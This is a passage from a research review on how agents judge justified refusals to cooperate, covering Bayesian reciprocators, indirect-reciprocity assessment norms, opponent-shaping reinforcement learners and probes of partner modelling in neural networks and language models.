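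This kind of forgiveness needs very little recursion, because the agent only has to know that the partner had no reason to refuse. A Bayesian learner that ignored its partner's changing beliefs would arrive at the same figures. It would go wrong one step later, if it refused the partner by mistake and then took the partner's retaliation for selfishness. So Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues emphasise one feature when explaining the agent's robustness, but say that a different one is needed to recognise justified withholding.

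### What the agent is told in advance

The agent also has information its rivals lack. Its list of possible types includes every type in the tournament, down to the rules the automata follow, and its calculations use the true error rate. The automata behave the same way at every error rate. The published version of generous tit-for-tat forgives at a rate optimal for a benefit of 3 and a cost of 1, so it is not tuned to other payoffs.

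Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues varied the starting belief of 0.5 and found that the value made little difference. Leaving some of the rivals off the agent's list would be a harder test, since the agent would then have to interpret each of them as a type it knows. The researchers suggest that later versions could learn the starting beliefs from experience, and even discover new types.

The selfish players in the simulations are also short-sighted. They maximise their payoff in the current game, so they never give to win trust. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues argue that the only way to fake conditional cooperation is to practise it. But a selfish player could practise it for most of a relationship and then keep everything in the last few rounds, and the simulations don't include such a player. They also don't subtract anything from the agent's payoff for its extra computation, which would matter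 if its advantage over a simpler strategy were small.

### The missing comparison

The simulation results reflect the agent's conditional generosity, learning and nested beliefs together, so they don't show how much the nesting adds. The prisoner's dilemma simulations compare a population of automata with the same population plus the Bayesian Reciprocator. *Computational Foundations of Human Social Intelligence* (Kleiman-Weiner, 2018) used the same kind of comparison for an earlier version of the model.

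Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues do not report a test of the Bayesian Reciprocator against a copy without nested beliefs. The supplementary figures described in their article cover other variations: different starting beliefs, the inequality-averse rival, mixtures of repetition and visibility, and a larger set of automata. Their code is public, so other researchers could run the test.

I would expect nesting to matter least in private play with few slips, where reciprocators seldom have cause to refuse each other.

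Nesting should matter most when others are watching. Suppose observers assume that a reciprocator treats everyone as she would treat a stranger. When she refuses a player known to be selfish, the observers' belief that she is a reciprocator falls from 0.5 to 0.17, when it should rise to 0.64, as in Bob's two readings of Alice's refusal. With enough selfish players, reciprocators would soon stop trusting one another.

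Devaine and colleagues use an evolutionary model to compare different depths of reasoning. Lenaerts, Saponara and colleagues (2024), in *Evolution of a theory of mind*, studied the Centipede Game, in which two players take turns choosing whether to claim the larger part of a growing pot or pass. They found that strategies with bounded reasoning can evolve and flourish under conditions that include occasional mistakes in the players' reasoning. Neither study tests the Bayesian Reciprocator.

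### Theory of mind in games with varying payoffs

*Adaptive Behavior in Variable Games Requires Theory of Mind* (Qi and Vul, 2020) makes a cleaner comparison for a simpler ability, using agents that differ only in whether they have theory of mind. Each agent adds a fixed multiple of its partner's payoff to its own. The multiple is 0 for a selfish agent, 1 for an altruistic one and −1 for a spiteful one. Agents without theory of mind assume that the partner chooses between its two moves at random. Agents with theory of mind infer the partner's multiple from its past choices and use that multiple to predict its next choice.

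Qi and Vul added tit-for-tat and had every pair play 100 rounds, each with new payoffs. They then simulated evolution, starting with equal shares of all seven types and using three increasingly varied sets of games.

| Games | Result of simulated evolution |
|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemmas with varying payoffs | Tit-for-tat dominates |
| Symmetric games, in which both players face the same payoffs | About 70% selfish agents without theory of mind and 30% selfish agents with it |
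| All games with two players and two moves each | Selfish agents with theory of mind dominate |

A selfish agent always does best by defecting in a single prisoner's dilemma, so it gains nothing from predicting its partner's move. In the widest set of games, the best move often depends on the partner's move, so predicting that move helps. Tit-for-tat does no better in these games than an agent that chooses at random.

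This design isolates theory of mind better than the tournaments of Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues do, but only at order 1. It also cannot capture justified withholding, because an agent's regard for its partner never changes. Qi and Vul left out higher orders partly to avoid an infinite regress, and partly because a choice between two moves reveals too little to support such complex inferences. As a result, an agent with theory of mind assumes that its partner has none, so it mispredicts partners like itself. This contributed to its weaker performance in symmetric games, though it still won in the widest set of games.

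A later study by the same two researchers, a chapter of Qi (2024), *Understanding the representation and dynamics of welfare tradeoff ratios*, adds a control agent that predicts its partner's moves from a fixed idea of what players are generally like and never learns about the individual. Agents that do learn have a unique advantage only when they keep the same partner while the payoffs keep changing. If partners change every round, the two kinds of agent behave identically because there is no time to learn about anyone. When both the partner and the payoffs stay the same, simpler methods do best, with tit-for-tat winning in the prisoner's dilemma and trial-and-error learning winning when each pair repeats a different game.

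In another chapter, agents can adjust their regard for each other, so they can reciprocate. The chapter includes a version of tit-for-tat that can handle changing payoffs. This player watches for choices in which the partner must give up some of its own payoff to increase the total for both. If the partner does so, the player values the partner's payoff as much as its own from then on. If the partner refuses, the player stops caring about the partner's payoff until it sees a more generous choice. About a quarter of the randomly generated games test the partner in this way.

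In Qi's simulations, agents that made graded estimates of how much their partner cared about them did well with and without noise. They had an advantage over agents that saw a partner's regard as all or nothing only when players were uncertain about the payoffs that others perceived. A tit-for-tat player with this all-or-nothing view could also compete in the Game Generator, where it would be a tougher rival for the Bayesian Reciprocator than selfish players and altruists, who treat every partner alike.

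## The view that records of conduct are enough

On this view, Carol does not need to know why Alice refused Bob. To decide whether to help Alice, she can look up Bob's label in the public record and apply the shared assessment rule. The rule gives Alice a new label, which the next observer can use.

In the reputation literature, Alice's act is first-order information and Bob's label is second-order information. Both are facts about conduct, not orders of theory of mind, and Carol can use both without considering what anyone thinks.

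### Four assessment rules

Most studies of indirect reciprocity use one of four assessment rules. The table shows the label that a donor receives under each.

| Donor's act | Recipient's label | Image scoring | Simple standing | Stern judging | Shunning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives | Good | Good | Good | Good | Good |
| Keeps | Good | Bad | Bad | Bad | Bad |
| Gives | Bad | Good | Good | Bad | Bad |
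| Keeps | Bad | Bad | Good | Good | Bad |

The rules differ only in how they judge behavior toward bad recipients. *When do stereotypes undermine indirect reciprocity?* therefore describes each rule with two numbers: the probability that giving to a bad recipient earns a good label, and the probability that refusing to give does. Simple standing is (1, 1), stern judging is (0, 1), image scoring is (1, 0) and shunning is (0, 0).

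Under image scoring, Carol ignores Bob's label, so she marks Alice down for refusing him whether he is generous or an exploiter. A longer record of refusals wouldn't help Carol, because the entries leave out what kind of person Alice refused. Looking at the recipient's label is not enough either. Under shunning, anyone who deals with a bad person becomes bad, whether they help or refuse, so Alice still loses her good name by refusing Bob when he is labelled bad.

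A small calculation shows how much damage this does. Suppose that everyone in a large population gives to people with good labels and refuses people with bad ones, except that one intended gift in twenty fails. Everyone starts with a good label and acts as donor once per round. Let h be the share of people with good labels. Under image scoring or shunning, a donor ends the round with a good label only if the recipient was good and the gift succeeded, so the share in the next round is

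h′ = 0.95h

Each failed gift creates a person with a bad label, the next donor refuses that person and becomes bad too, and the label spreads. Fewer than half the population are good after 14 rounds and fewer than a tenth after 45. Under simple standing or stern judging, donors who meet a bad recipient refuse and come out good:

h′ = 0.95h + (1 − h)

The share now settles at about 95%. Nobody in this population intends to give to a bad recipient, so only the last entry in the table matters here, the one for a donor who keeps when the recipient is bad.

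Image scoring also creates the scoring dilemma described earlier. Suppose a gift takes 1 from the donor and gives the recipient 3, and everyone is equally likely to be donor or recipient in their next game. Alice can then expect to be a recipient once, on average, before she is next a donor. If Bob is good and she refuses him, she saves 1 but has a bad label until she can repair it with a gift, and meanwhile she loses an expected 3, so she gives. If Bob is bad and she refuses him under simple standing, she saves 1 and loses nothing. Under image scoring she loses an expected 3 for that refusal too, so she would do better to give to Bob however he has behaved.

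### The leading eight

In this research, a social norm in the full sense combines an assessment rule with an action rule, which specifies when donors should give. Both rules may depend on the donor's own label as well as the recipient's. There are four combinations of labels and two possible acts, so the assessment rule must cover eight cases and the action rule four. Each of these twelve cases has two options, so there are 2¹², or 4,096, possible norms.

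Theorists looked for norms that keep nearly everyone cooperating when errors are rare, and under which anyone who follows a different action rule earns less. They found eight assessment rules that qualify, each with a matching action rule. *Indirect reciprocity with stochastic and dual reputation updates* (Murase and Hilbe, 2023) lists all eight, which have some features in common.

| Donor's label | Recipient's label | What the donor should do | Label after giving | Label after keeping |
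|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Good | Give | Good | Bad |
| Good | Bad | Keep | Good or bad | Good |
| Bad | Good | Give | Good | Bad |
| Bad | Bad | Depends on the next two entries | Good or bad | Good or bad |

There are eight rules because three assessments are left open, with two options each. When both people are bad, the donor should give only if giving would restore a good label and refusing would not. The eight include simple standing and stern judging, but not image scoring or shunning, because under all eight a good donor who refuses a bad recipient stays good.

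Ohtsuki and Iwasa (2006), in *The leading eight*, conclude that successful norms are nice, retaliatory, apologetic and forgiving. Under these norms, people in good standing help one another. Anyone who refuses to help a person in good standing loses their own, and regains it by helping such a person once. Ohtsuki and Iwasa count justifying punishment as part of being retaliatory.

Murase and Hilbe argue that good people have to refuse to give to bad ones. Nearly everyone in a cooperative population is good, so if good people also gave to bad ones, a bad label would do its owner no harm, and nobody would have a reason to give to others to earn a good one. But donors will refuse only if they can do so without losing their own good labels, as the incentives under image scoring show.

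When errors are rare, stability requires only that the benefit of a gift exceed its cost. This agrees with the calculation for Alice above, in which she saves the cost of one gift and loses the expected benefit of another. Glynatsi, Hilbe and Murase (2025), in *Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise*, have since worked out every stable norm for public assessment with various kinds of error, and the leading eight appear again. All these results assume public assessment, and the rules do less well when people judge privately and their labels can differ.

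### Contrite tit-for-tat

Labels can also end a feud between two people who keep meeting. Robert Sugden proposed a strategy that does this in *The Economics of Rights, Cooperation and Welfare* (1986), and later writers named it contrite tit-for-tat. *Equal Pay for all Prisoners / The Logic of Contrition* (Boerlijst, Nowak and Sigmund, 1997) defines it in terms of standing, which can be good or bad. A player is provoked if she is in good standing and her partner is not. The strategy is to keep when provoked and give otherwise. Keeping without being provoked puts a player in bad standing, and any other move puts her in good standing.

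Suppose Alice and Bob both follow this strategy and take turns as donor, and Bob keeps by accident.

| Turn | Act | Reason | Alice's standing afterwards | Bob's standing afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Bob keeps | Accident | Good | Bad |
| 2 | Alice keeps | Bob has provoked her | Good | Bad |
| 3 | Bob gives | He is in bad standing, so Alice's refusal doesn't provoke him | Good | Good |
| 4 | Alice gives | Both are in good standing | Good | Good |

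Here Bob accepts one refusal and cooperation resumes, whereas two ordinary tit-for-tat players would still be refusing each other at turn 4. If the players move simultaneously, recovery takes one round, in which Alice keeps and Bob gives.

Two Bayesian Reciprocators made the same four moves in the earlier example, provided that Bob modelled Alice's belief about him. He gave at his second turn because he worked out that her belief had fallen to 0.17 and that a reciprocator with that belief would refuse. Under contrite tit-for-tat, he gives because he is in bad standing and she is not, so he doesn't have to estimate her belief or keep any probabilities.

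Bob also doesn't need to convince Alice that his refusal was an accident. If giving takes 1 from the giver and adds 3 to the receiver, his refusal leaves him 1 better off and her 3 worse off, and her refusal then does the reverse. Each finishes 2 worse off than if both had given throughout. The game theorist Roger Myerson calls the strategy "getting even", according to FAO's *Co-operation and limited rationality*. If Bob refused on purpose and then made amends, he would lose the same 2, so Alice can treat accidents and occasional greed alike without encouraging greed.

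In *Mistakes allow evolutionary stability in the repeated prisoner's dilemma game*, Boyd (1989) proves that a modified tit-for-tat can be evolutionarily stable if players always have some chance of making a mistake. The proof requires a strategy to be the best reply to itself after every possible history, including histories that only a mistake could produce. Ordinary tit-for-tat fails this test because, after a mistake, a player does better to accept one defection than to retaliate. Always defecting passes it, so stability alone doesn't guarantee cooperation. But Boerlijst and colleagues report that contrite tit-for-tat invades a population of defectors just as well as ordinary tit-for-tat does. Generous tit-for-tat and win-stay-lose-shift do very poorly among defectors and need some other strategy to establish cooperation first.

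The Bayesian Reciprocator does have one advantage in this exchange. If one act in ten is a mistake, it forgives a single refusal by a trusted partner without retaliating. A contrite player retaliates once even after a hundred gifts, because standing does not record them.

The strategy also depends on both players agreeing about what happened. Boerlijst and colleagues point out that if Alice wrongly believes Bob is in bad standing, the two fall into the same kind of feud as tit-for-tat players. *Arbitration supports reciprocity when there are frequent perception errors* (Boyd and Mathew, 2021) proposes a form of tit-for-tat that uses arbitration for such disagreements.

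### When a label can replace a belief

In the Bayesian version of the story, Bob knew Alice's starting belief, and both had seen the move that led her to update it to 0.17. Anyone who saw that move could work out whether she had grounds to refuse. Her standing under contrite tit-for-tat records the answer in a single bit. As long as everyone sees the same events and applies the same rule, her standing can replace a second-order belief, because the shared record would not misstate anything about her view of Bob.

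But Carol cannot tell from a label what kind of person Alice is. If Alice is selfish and refuses Bob, who has a bad label, simple standing gives her a good label, even though she would have refused anyone. The label means only that her refusal was permissible. By contrast, Carol's Bayesian calculation in the opening example still left a 33% chance that Alice was selfish after she refused Bob in return.

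This matters little if exploiters are rare, because a selfish person soon refuses someone good and loses her label. It matters more when they are common. Suppose a share s of the population always keeps, and everyone else gives to the good and refuses the bad without mistakes. Under simple standing or stern judging, the second group always has good labels. A selfish player has one only if the last person she refused was bad. If g is the share of selfish players with good labels, then

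g = s × (1 − g), so g = s / (1 + s)

If a tenth of the population is selfish, about 9% of the selfish players pass as good at any moment. That share rises to a third if half the population is selfish, and other players waste gifts on the ones who pass.

A simple remedy is to leave the donor's label unchanged when she refuses a bad recipient. A good donor then stays good, but a selfish donor who has refused a good person stays bad until she gives. Four of the leading eight treat refusals this way. Sasaki, Okada and Nakai (2017) propose one of them, the Staying norm, in *The evolution of conditional moral assessment in indirect reciprocity*. It leaves the donor's label unchanged whenever the recipient is bad, even if the donor gives.

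Leaving the label unchanged also gives nearly the same result as Bayes' rule. In the earlier example, Alice's refusal gave Bob no evidence about whether she was a reciprocator or selfish, so Bayes' rule would not change his belief. A rule that leaves her label unchanged gives the same result without the calculation.

Theorists can build other inferences into a rule in the same way. Murase and Hilbe also study norms that change the recipient's label. Under one such norm, bystanders who see Alice refuse Bob conclude that he must already have had a bad reputation. Reasoning this out would involve attributing knowledge to Alice, but someone following the rule only has to change Bob's label. They find that updating recipients' labels can help a population recover from errors faster, although norms that correct errors quickly need a higher benefit from cooperation to be stable.

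### Responses that differ by opponent

Shared labels may also be unnecessary. In *Emergence of cooperation due to opponent-specific responses in Prisoner's Dilemma*, Morozov and Feigel (2026) obtain high levels of cooperation from individuals whose willingness to cooperate merely varies with the opponent. They assume no genetic relatedness, population structure or explicit reciprocal arrangement, but individuals must meet more than once and recognise each other consistently.

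Morozov explained the model in a Nautilus interview, *Does Cooperation Beat Cheating After All?* In older models, each individual has the same probability of cooperating with everyone it meets. In the new one, an individual might cooperate with its own group and group three but cheat group two. In Morozov's example, two players each get 10 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 20 and its partner loses 10. These are the payoffs of a donation game with a cost of 10 and a benefit of 20. When each individual has a single probability of cooperating, everyone in the simulated populations ends up defecting in about 500 generations.

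The cooperation that emerges in the new model is temporary. A group that several others favour grows quickly until it makes up most of the population. If its members cooperate with one another, payoffs stay high until a mutant displaces the group and a chaotic transition follows. If they don't, the population eventually collapses, because by then the group's members have almost nobody else to interact with.

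The study's abstract does not mention justified refusal, and the mechanism doesn't depend on it. In Morozov's example, whether Carol helps Alice depends on which group Alice belongs to. Carol doesn't need to interpret what Alice did to Bob, and Bob can't earn help from Alice by behaving better if she cheats everyone in his group. The result is good evidence that populations can cooperate without distinguishing justified refusals from selfish ones, but it doesn't show that they could make that distinction without theory of mind.

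The abstract does say that individuals might respond to an opponent's "patterns of behavior" as well as its appearance. If those patterns included how Alice treats other people, Carol would still need at least an assessment rule to avoid turning against Alice for refusing an exploiter.

### How people judge a justified refusal

In the experiments described at the start of the report, people rated refusing to help someone unhelpful as neither good nor bad. They also rated the other three combinations of act and recipient. These are Yamamoto and colleagues' median ratings, on a scale from 3 to 15.

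| Donor's act | Night shift | Personal advice | Giving game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helps a good person | 13 | 13 | 11 |
| Helps a bad person | 12 | 12 | 11 |
| Refuses a bad person | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Refuses a good person | 6 | 6 | 8 |

Participants thought well of donors who helped a bad person, which rules out stern judging and shunning as descriptions of the typical participant. They also distinguished the two kinds of refusal, which people who use image scoring would not do. Simple standing comes closest of the four rules, but under it a donor who refuses a bad person should get a good rating, and participants gave such donors a middling one.

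Participants knew nothing about the donor's earlier conduct, so a rating of 9 could mean either that a justified refusal makes a donor's reputation neutral or that it leaves her reputation unchanged. Yamamoto, Okada and Suzuki separated these possibilities in *Gradual reputation dynamics evolve and sustain cooperation in indirect reciprocity* (2025) by giving the donor a reputation too. They showed each participant one of 18 scenarios, which varied the donor's and recipient's reputations (good, bad or unknown) and whether the donor helped or refused.

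The second reading turned out to be right. Helping moved the donor up one step on a scale of bad, neutral and good, and refusing moved her down one step, except that refusing a bad recipient left her label unchanged. This rule resembles one of the leading eight, extended to three labels. Because justified refusals don't improve a donor's label, selfish people can't gain a good name by refusing one another.

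The researchers then tested whether such a norm could support cooperation. They assumed that everyone judges by it and shares the resulting labels, and let eight action rules compete, one for each possible set of people to help. Helping gave the recipient a payoff of 3 and reduced the helper's by 1. In one simulation, 2% of intended gifts failed and a mutation rate of 2% kept introducing every rule. Unconditional defectors spread first. People who helped only those with neutral labels then took over, with a cooperation rate of about a third, before people who helped only the good replaced them. Finally, people who helped both the good and the neutral became the majority, and cooperation rose to nearly 100%. The norm's success depends on errors or mutation, because without them the strange rule of helping only neutral people is evolutionarily stable.

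People seem to apply much the same standard when they belong to one of the groups involved. Tateishi and Imada (2026), in *Social norms and group-bounded indirect reciprocity*, divided 604 participants in Japan into two groups by whether they preferred paintings by Klee or Kandinsky. Each participant then rated 16 donors in a giving game from 0 to 100. Donors who had refused a good recipient scored 16 points lower than those who had refused a bad one. Group membership made no clear difference to this gap, although the researchers had expected it to be bigger when donor and recipient both came from the participant's own group. Participants also rated donors more highly for giving to a good recipient than to a bad one, and this difference was about 6 points larger within their own group than within the other.

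One result from the same experiment does not fit easily with the view that labels guide cooperation. Tateishi and Imada also asked participants whether they themselves would give to each donor. The odds that participants said they would give were about three times as high for a donor who had refused a good recipient as for one who had refused a bad recipient, although they had rated the first donor lower. Tateishi and Imada did not expect this and have no clear explanation. The question was hypothetical and the analysis exploratory, so the finding needs repeating before anyone relies on it.

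Tateishi and Imada report that earlier experiments in which participants actually gave money also had mixed results. In one by Milinski and colleagues, seeing whom a person had refused to help did not change how participants treated that person. Ule and colleagues found that people who gave conditionally considered only the donor's act about twice as often as they considered the recipient too. But Swakman and colleagues found that participants were more likely to help someone who had refused a bad recipient than someone who had refused a good one, and Bolton and colleagues found the most cooperation when participants had information about both the donor's act and the recipient. Tateishi and Imada suggest that people playing the game have more to remember than people who only judge it. If so, even keeping the records these rules require may be demanding.

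This evidence does not settle whether people who excuse a justified refusal are applying a rule or thinking about the donor's beliefs. Under several of the leading eight, the donor's reputation would stay unchanged, and a Bayesian observer with nested beliefs would judge the donor in roughly the same way. If the donor did not know about the recipient's bad record, an observer who used only labels would still excuse the refusal, but one who considered the donor's beliefs would not. The two studies by Yamamoto and his co-authors and the one by Tateishi and Imada varied reputations and acts but not what the donor knew. In Tateishi and Imada's giving game, donors always learned how the recipient had behaved.

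### Games without a named cooperative act

Supporters of nested beliefs can reply that assessment rules work only in a fixed game with named acts. In the model of Murase and Hilbe, every donor faces the same cost and benefit and chooses between cooperating and defecting, and observers know which act is which. In the Game Generator of Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, the options are unlabelled and the payoffs change.

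Suppose Alice can pay 1 to give Bob 3, pay 2 to give Carol 7, or do nothing, and she thinks each has a 50% chance of being a reciprocator. The Bayesian Reciprocator's formula gives a value of −1 + 3 × 0.5 = 0.5 for helping Bob and −2 + 7 × 0.5 = 1.5 for helping Carol, so Alice helps Carol. An observer with an assessment rule must then decide whether she has refused Bob. If he counts her choice as refusing a good person, he marks her down for the most generous option she had. But counting any gift as cooperation would let people keep a good label by always choosing the cheapest gift.

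Varying costs cause a similar difficulty. When a gift costs 2.5 and is worth 3 to the recipient, a Bayesian Reciprocator gives only if it is more than 83% confident in the recipient. It therefore refuses many people it thinks fairly well of. An observer who uses the formula would hardly think worse of it for this, but under simple standing it would lose its good label each time it refused someone in good standing.

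This objection is serious for the rules in the table, but people who favour records can adapt those rules. Observers could define cooperation by its effects, for example as giving up some of one's own payoff to raise the total. Qi's version of tit-for-tat for changing payoffs uses a test of this kind. Observers could also replace the two labels with a public score from 0 to 1 and expect donors to give whenever the score times the benefit exceeds the cost. The Bayesian Reciprocator uses the same rule for a single recipient, but with a private belief in place of the shared score. With a public score, observers could judge refusals in games with any costs and benefits by reasoning only about conduct, as long as Alice and everyone who judged her saw the same score.

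## The view that training against varied partners is enough

The Bayesian Reciprocator and the assessment rules both rely on a designer to decide in advance how agents should interpret a refusal. On the third view, designers can skip this step and let each agent learn whichever inferences about its partners benefit it.

Simple versions of this idea fail. Reinforcement learning adjusts an agent's policy, the rule it uses to choose moves, in small steps that raise its payoff. When two such learners play the repeated prisoner's dilemma, each treats the other as a fixed part of the environment, and both usually end up defecting.

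### Learners that anticipate learning

Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, addressed this failure by changing what the agent maximises. Let θ₁ be the numbers that define the agent's policy, θ₂ the numbers that define its partner's, and V₁ the payoff the agent can expect from the two policies together. An ordinary or "naive" learner adjusts θ₁ to raise V₁(θ₁, θ₂). A LOLA agent, named after the paper's initials, adjusts θ₁ to raise

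V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂)

where Δθ₂ is the next adjustment that a naive partner would make. That adjustment depends on θ₁, so the agent can influence it. If Bob answers refusals with refusals, Alice's next adjustment will be towards giving, which benefits Bob. Researchers call this opponent shaping.

Foerster and colleagues used a prisoner's dilemma in which each player gets −1 if both cooperate and −2 if both defect. A lone defector gets 0 and its partner −3. These are the average payoffs per round:

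| Pairing | First player | Second player |
|---|---|---|
| Naive and naive | −1.99 | −1.99 |
| Naive and LOLA | −1.54 | −1.28 |
| LOLA and LOLA | −1.04 | −1.04 |
| LOLA and second-order LOLA | −1.14 | −1.17 |

Two LOLA agents usually arrive at tit-for-tat, though each wrongly assumes that its partner is naive. Bob considers how Alice will react to his behaviour but not that she may be doing the same with him, so the recursion stops after one step. The second-order agent in the last row goes one step further and correctly assumes that its partner is a LOLA agent, yet both players earn less.

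Adding more levels doesn't reliably fix the false assumption. In *COLA*, Willi, Letcher and colleagues (2022) measured the mismatch between the adjustment each agent expects and the one its partner makes. In one simple game, the mismatch grew at higher levels if the agents assumed large learning steps, and almost disappeared if they assumed small ones. Instead of working up through the levels, Willi and colleagues trained neural networks to find a pair of learning rules, each based on a correct prediction of the other.

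Some shaping methods do include nested beliefs. Sane, Sivachandran and Paleja (2026), in *Differentiable Belief-based Opponent Shaping*, study games with hidden roles, where an agent estimates what each observer believes about its role and chooses moves partly for their effect on those beliefs. They prove that this method has the same mathematical structure as LOLA, except that their agent influences its partner's beliefs instead of the parameters of its partner's policy.

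### How extortion turns into cooperation

*Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025) also describes a second family of methods, which do not use a formula for the partner's learning. The agent plays many games in a row against a partner that learns between games, and discovers by trial and error how its own behaviour affects what the partner learns to do.

Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*, used this approach to explain why shaping produces cooperation. Their agents learned to extort naive learners. The payoffs were those of a donation game in which a player who cooperates loses 1 and gives its partner 2. Suppose an extortioner cooperates three-quarters of the time as long as its partner always cooperates, and stops if the partner stops. The extortioner then earns 2 − 0.75 = 1.25 per round and the partner earns −1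 + 0.75 × 2 = 0.5. The partner earns less than the extortioner but more than the 0 it would get if both defected, so it learns to cooperate.

When two extortioners train against each other, each makes cooperation worthwhile for the other, and both become more cooperative. Meulemans and colleagues found that a mixed group of naive and learning-aware agents reaches cooperation this way. A group of only learning-aware agents stays in mutual defection because none of them observes a partner learning.

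They explain LOLA's success in the same way. A LOLA agent simulates a naive learner that starts with the real partner's policy. If it simulates only a few learning steps, that learner still resembles the partner, and two LOLA agents cooperate. If it simulates many, each agent tries to extort its partner as if it were a naive learner, and both earn little.

### Cooperation without a model of learning

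Weis and colleagues tried to get the same result without dividing agents into naive and learning-aware ones. They used the same payoffs in games of 100 rounds. The learning agents are recurrent neural networks, which read the game round by round and keep a running memory of it. Each network plays half of its games against fixed players. Each fixed player has five probabilities of cooperating, one for the opening round and one for each possible outcome of the previous round, all drawn at random between 0 and 1.

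Training changes a network's weights between games. During a game the weights stay the same but the memory changes, so the network can still adapt to a partner it was told nothing about. Researchers call this in-context learning.

Weis and colleagues tried two training algorithms. Advantage actor-critic, a standard method, makes a move more likely if it led to a better result than the network predicted. Predictive policy improvement, which they introduce, trains the network to predict how games continue, including its own moves. Before each move, the agent simulates the next 15 rounds and shifts its choice towards the option with the higher simulated payoff. The games it plays become new training data. With both algorithms, the learners came to cooperate with each other across 10 training runs with different random starting points.

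To find out why, the researchers used predictive policy improvement to study the process step by step. They began with a network trained only against fixed players. It learned to identify its partner's strategy during the game and switch to the response that earned it the most reward. Against a player who always cooperates, that response is to defect.

They then froze this network's weights and trained a new network against it. The new network learned to extort the frozen one by exploiting its readiness to adapt. Finally, they let two extortioners train against each other. Each drew the other towards cooperation during the game, and the weight updates reinforced the change.

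In the full experiment, these pressures act together. The fixed players reward a network for adapting, adapting exposes it to extortion by other learners, and mutual extortion turns into cooperation. When the researchers repeated the separate stages with the standard algorithm, it was less stable. Pairs of extortioners moved towards cooperation at first, but some later fell back into mutual defection.

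### What happens when a condition is missing

Weis and colleagues also changed the set-up in two ways to see whether cooperation survived. In one, they told the network at the start of each game whom it was facing. For a fixed player, it received the probabilities that define the player's strategy, and for another learner it received a row of zeros. In the other, they removed the fixed players, so the network played only against another learner. Both variations ended in mutual defection.

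The researchers conclude that cooperation depends on having to infer the partner's strategy. The result with no fixed players supports this, since a network that meets only one kind of partner has little reason to learn how to tell partners apart. (For predictive policy improvement, they also replaced the games used for pretraining with random moves, so more than the pool of partners changed.)

The result with identities is harder to interpret. Telling the network whom it faces removes the need for inference, but also lets it treat fixed players and learners differently. Perhaps unlabelled networks cooperate because defecting immediately would lower their reward if the partner turned out to be a fixed player worth cooperating with. To separate these explanations, researchers could reveal only whether the partner is a learner and keep each fixed player's strategy hidden.

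*The Role of Network Topology and Opponent Information in Shaping Cooperation* (2026) also reports that identity information can hinder cooperation among agents that choose their partners. Without identities, defecting agents could not tell cooperators from retaliators, so they could not count on profiting from defection. The paper attributes the harm to identities making learning harder, which mattered less when agents saw longer histories of play.

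Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*, go further and use training to find the learning rule itself. Their agent initially trains against copies of itself, naive learners and players that almost always make the same move. In use, it sees only the moves, its own rewards and its own payoff table. It achieved the best average score in tournaments covering five games. However, when it trained against a copy, each received the average of their two payoffs. This rewarded cooperation between copies directly, whereas Weis and colleagues rewarded each network only for its own payoff.

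### What kind of refusal the networks learn

Nobody built nested beliefs into these networks, and the experiment doesn't show whether they developed any. The fixed players have no beliefs to model. Another learner has a changing memory of the game, which plays much the same role as Alice's belief about Bob. But both learners see the same moves, so a network could learn directly how partners tend to respond to each kind of history.

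This is the table Bob could have used instead of a model of Alice's belief, compressed into a network's weights. Weis and colleagues kept the payoffs the same throughout, so their experiment doesn't show whether the networks would do better than the table if the payoffs changed.

It doesn't test justified withholding either. There are only two players, so nobody has to judge how one partner treated another, and players never make a move by mistake or misperceive one. The networks' refusals fall between the two kinds. Like justified refusals, they depend on what the partner has done, but only because the network is maximising its own payoff, so a network that recognises an unconditional cooperator will exploit it.

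Experiments with reputations come closer to Carol's problem. In *Learning to cooperate in a changing world* (2026), agents that start out always defecting can learn the action rule of any of the leading eight norms, including refusing to cooperate with people who have bad labels. But they learn only how to act on labels, because the researchers supply the assessment rule, which assigns the labels.

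Learning to judge other players seems to be harder. *The Reciprocity Gradient* describes agents with one network for choosing acts and another for sending signals about other players. When each ordered pair met only once, so that agents had to rely on reputation, the signalling network ended up giving the same output for every player in every run. The acts chosen by the other network still varied by partner in six of seven runs. The training signal reaching the signalling network was about a fifth as strong as when pairs met repeatedly.

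Agents that do develop their own rule may develop a strange one. In *Learning to cooperate with emergent reputation via multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2026), ten agents learned a norm under which cooperation lowers the opponent's reputation by about 1 and defection raises it by about 1. The norm sustains a stable pattern of alternating moves, but it has little in common with a norm that excuses justified refusals to cooperate.

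### Looking for beliefs inside trained agents

Researchers can check what a network represents with a linear probe, a simple classifier trained to predict a particular fact from the network's internal activity. In *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)*, Mon-Williams, Taylor-Davies and colleagues (2025) did this with recurrent networks trained on Overcooked-AI, a game in which two players share a kitchen and a score. Partners differed in how fast they prepared ingredients and served soup, and the network could control which task its partner did.

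Training did not reward the network for recognising partners as such, but probes could read the partner's speeds from the network's memory, and did so better as the game went on. The probes did much worse if the network had trained without any control over its partner's task. This suggests that networks learn about partners when they can use the knowledge to influence them, as they can in the prisoner's dilemma. But the partners had no opinion of the network for it to represent. Mon-Williams and colleagues leave to future work the question of whether such networks can represent how others perceive them.

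Language models also acquire some ability to represent beliefs without a dedicated component. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which probes detected story characters' beliefs in the activity of two small models. Shifting that activity in the direction the probes had found changed the models' answers, so the representations influenced behaviour. The representations also changed with irrelevant details of wording. *TriEx* (2026) reports that language-model agents play a game differently when researchers alter their beliefs about opponents, such as how aggressive an opponent is. Neither result requires theory of mind above order 1.

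Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Mind or Message?*, tested order 2 with language models that had negotiated over five issues. They asked each model which issue its partner believed the model cared about most. The answers matched the partner's stated belief 72.5% of the time, although that belief was correct only 51.2% of the time. Even if the models predicted every correct belief, they must also have predicted at least about 44% of the mistaken ones (21.3 of the remaining 48.8 percentage points), when a random guess would be right 20% of the time.

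That is some evidence of second-order inference, but both negotiators had the same transcript, so a model could often predict its partner's mistake by reporting what the conversation would suggest to any reader. Li and colleagues conclude that the models follow the conversation much better than they follow what their partner is thinking.

### A test for nested beliefs and excused refusals

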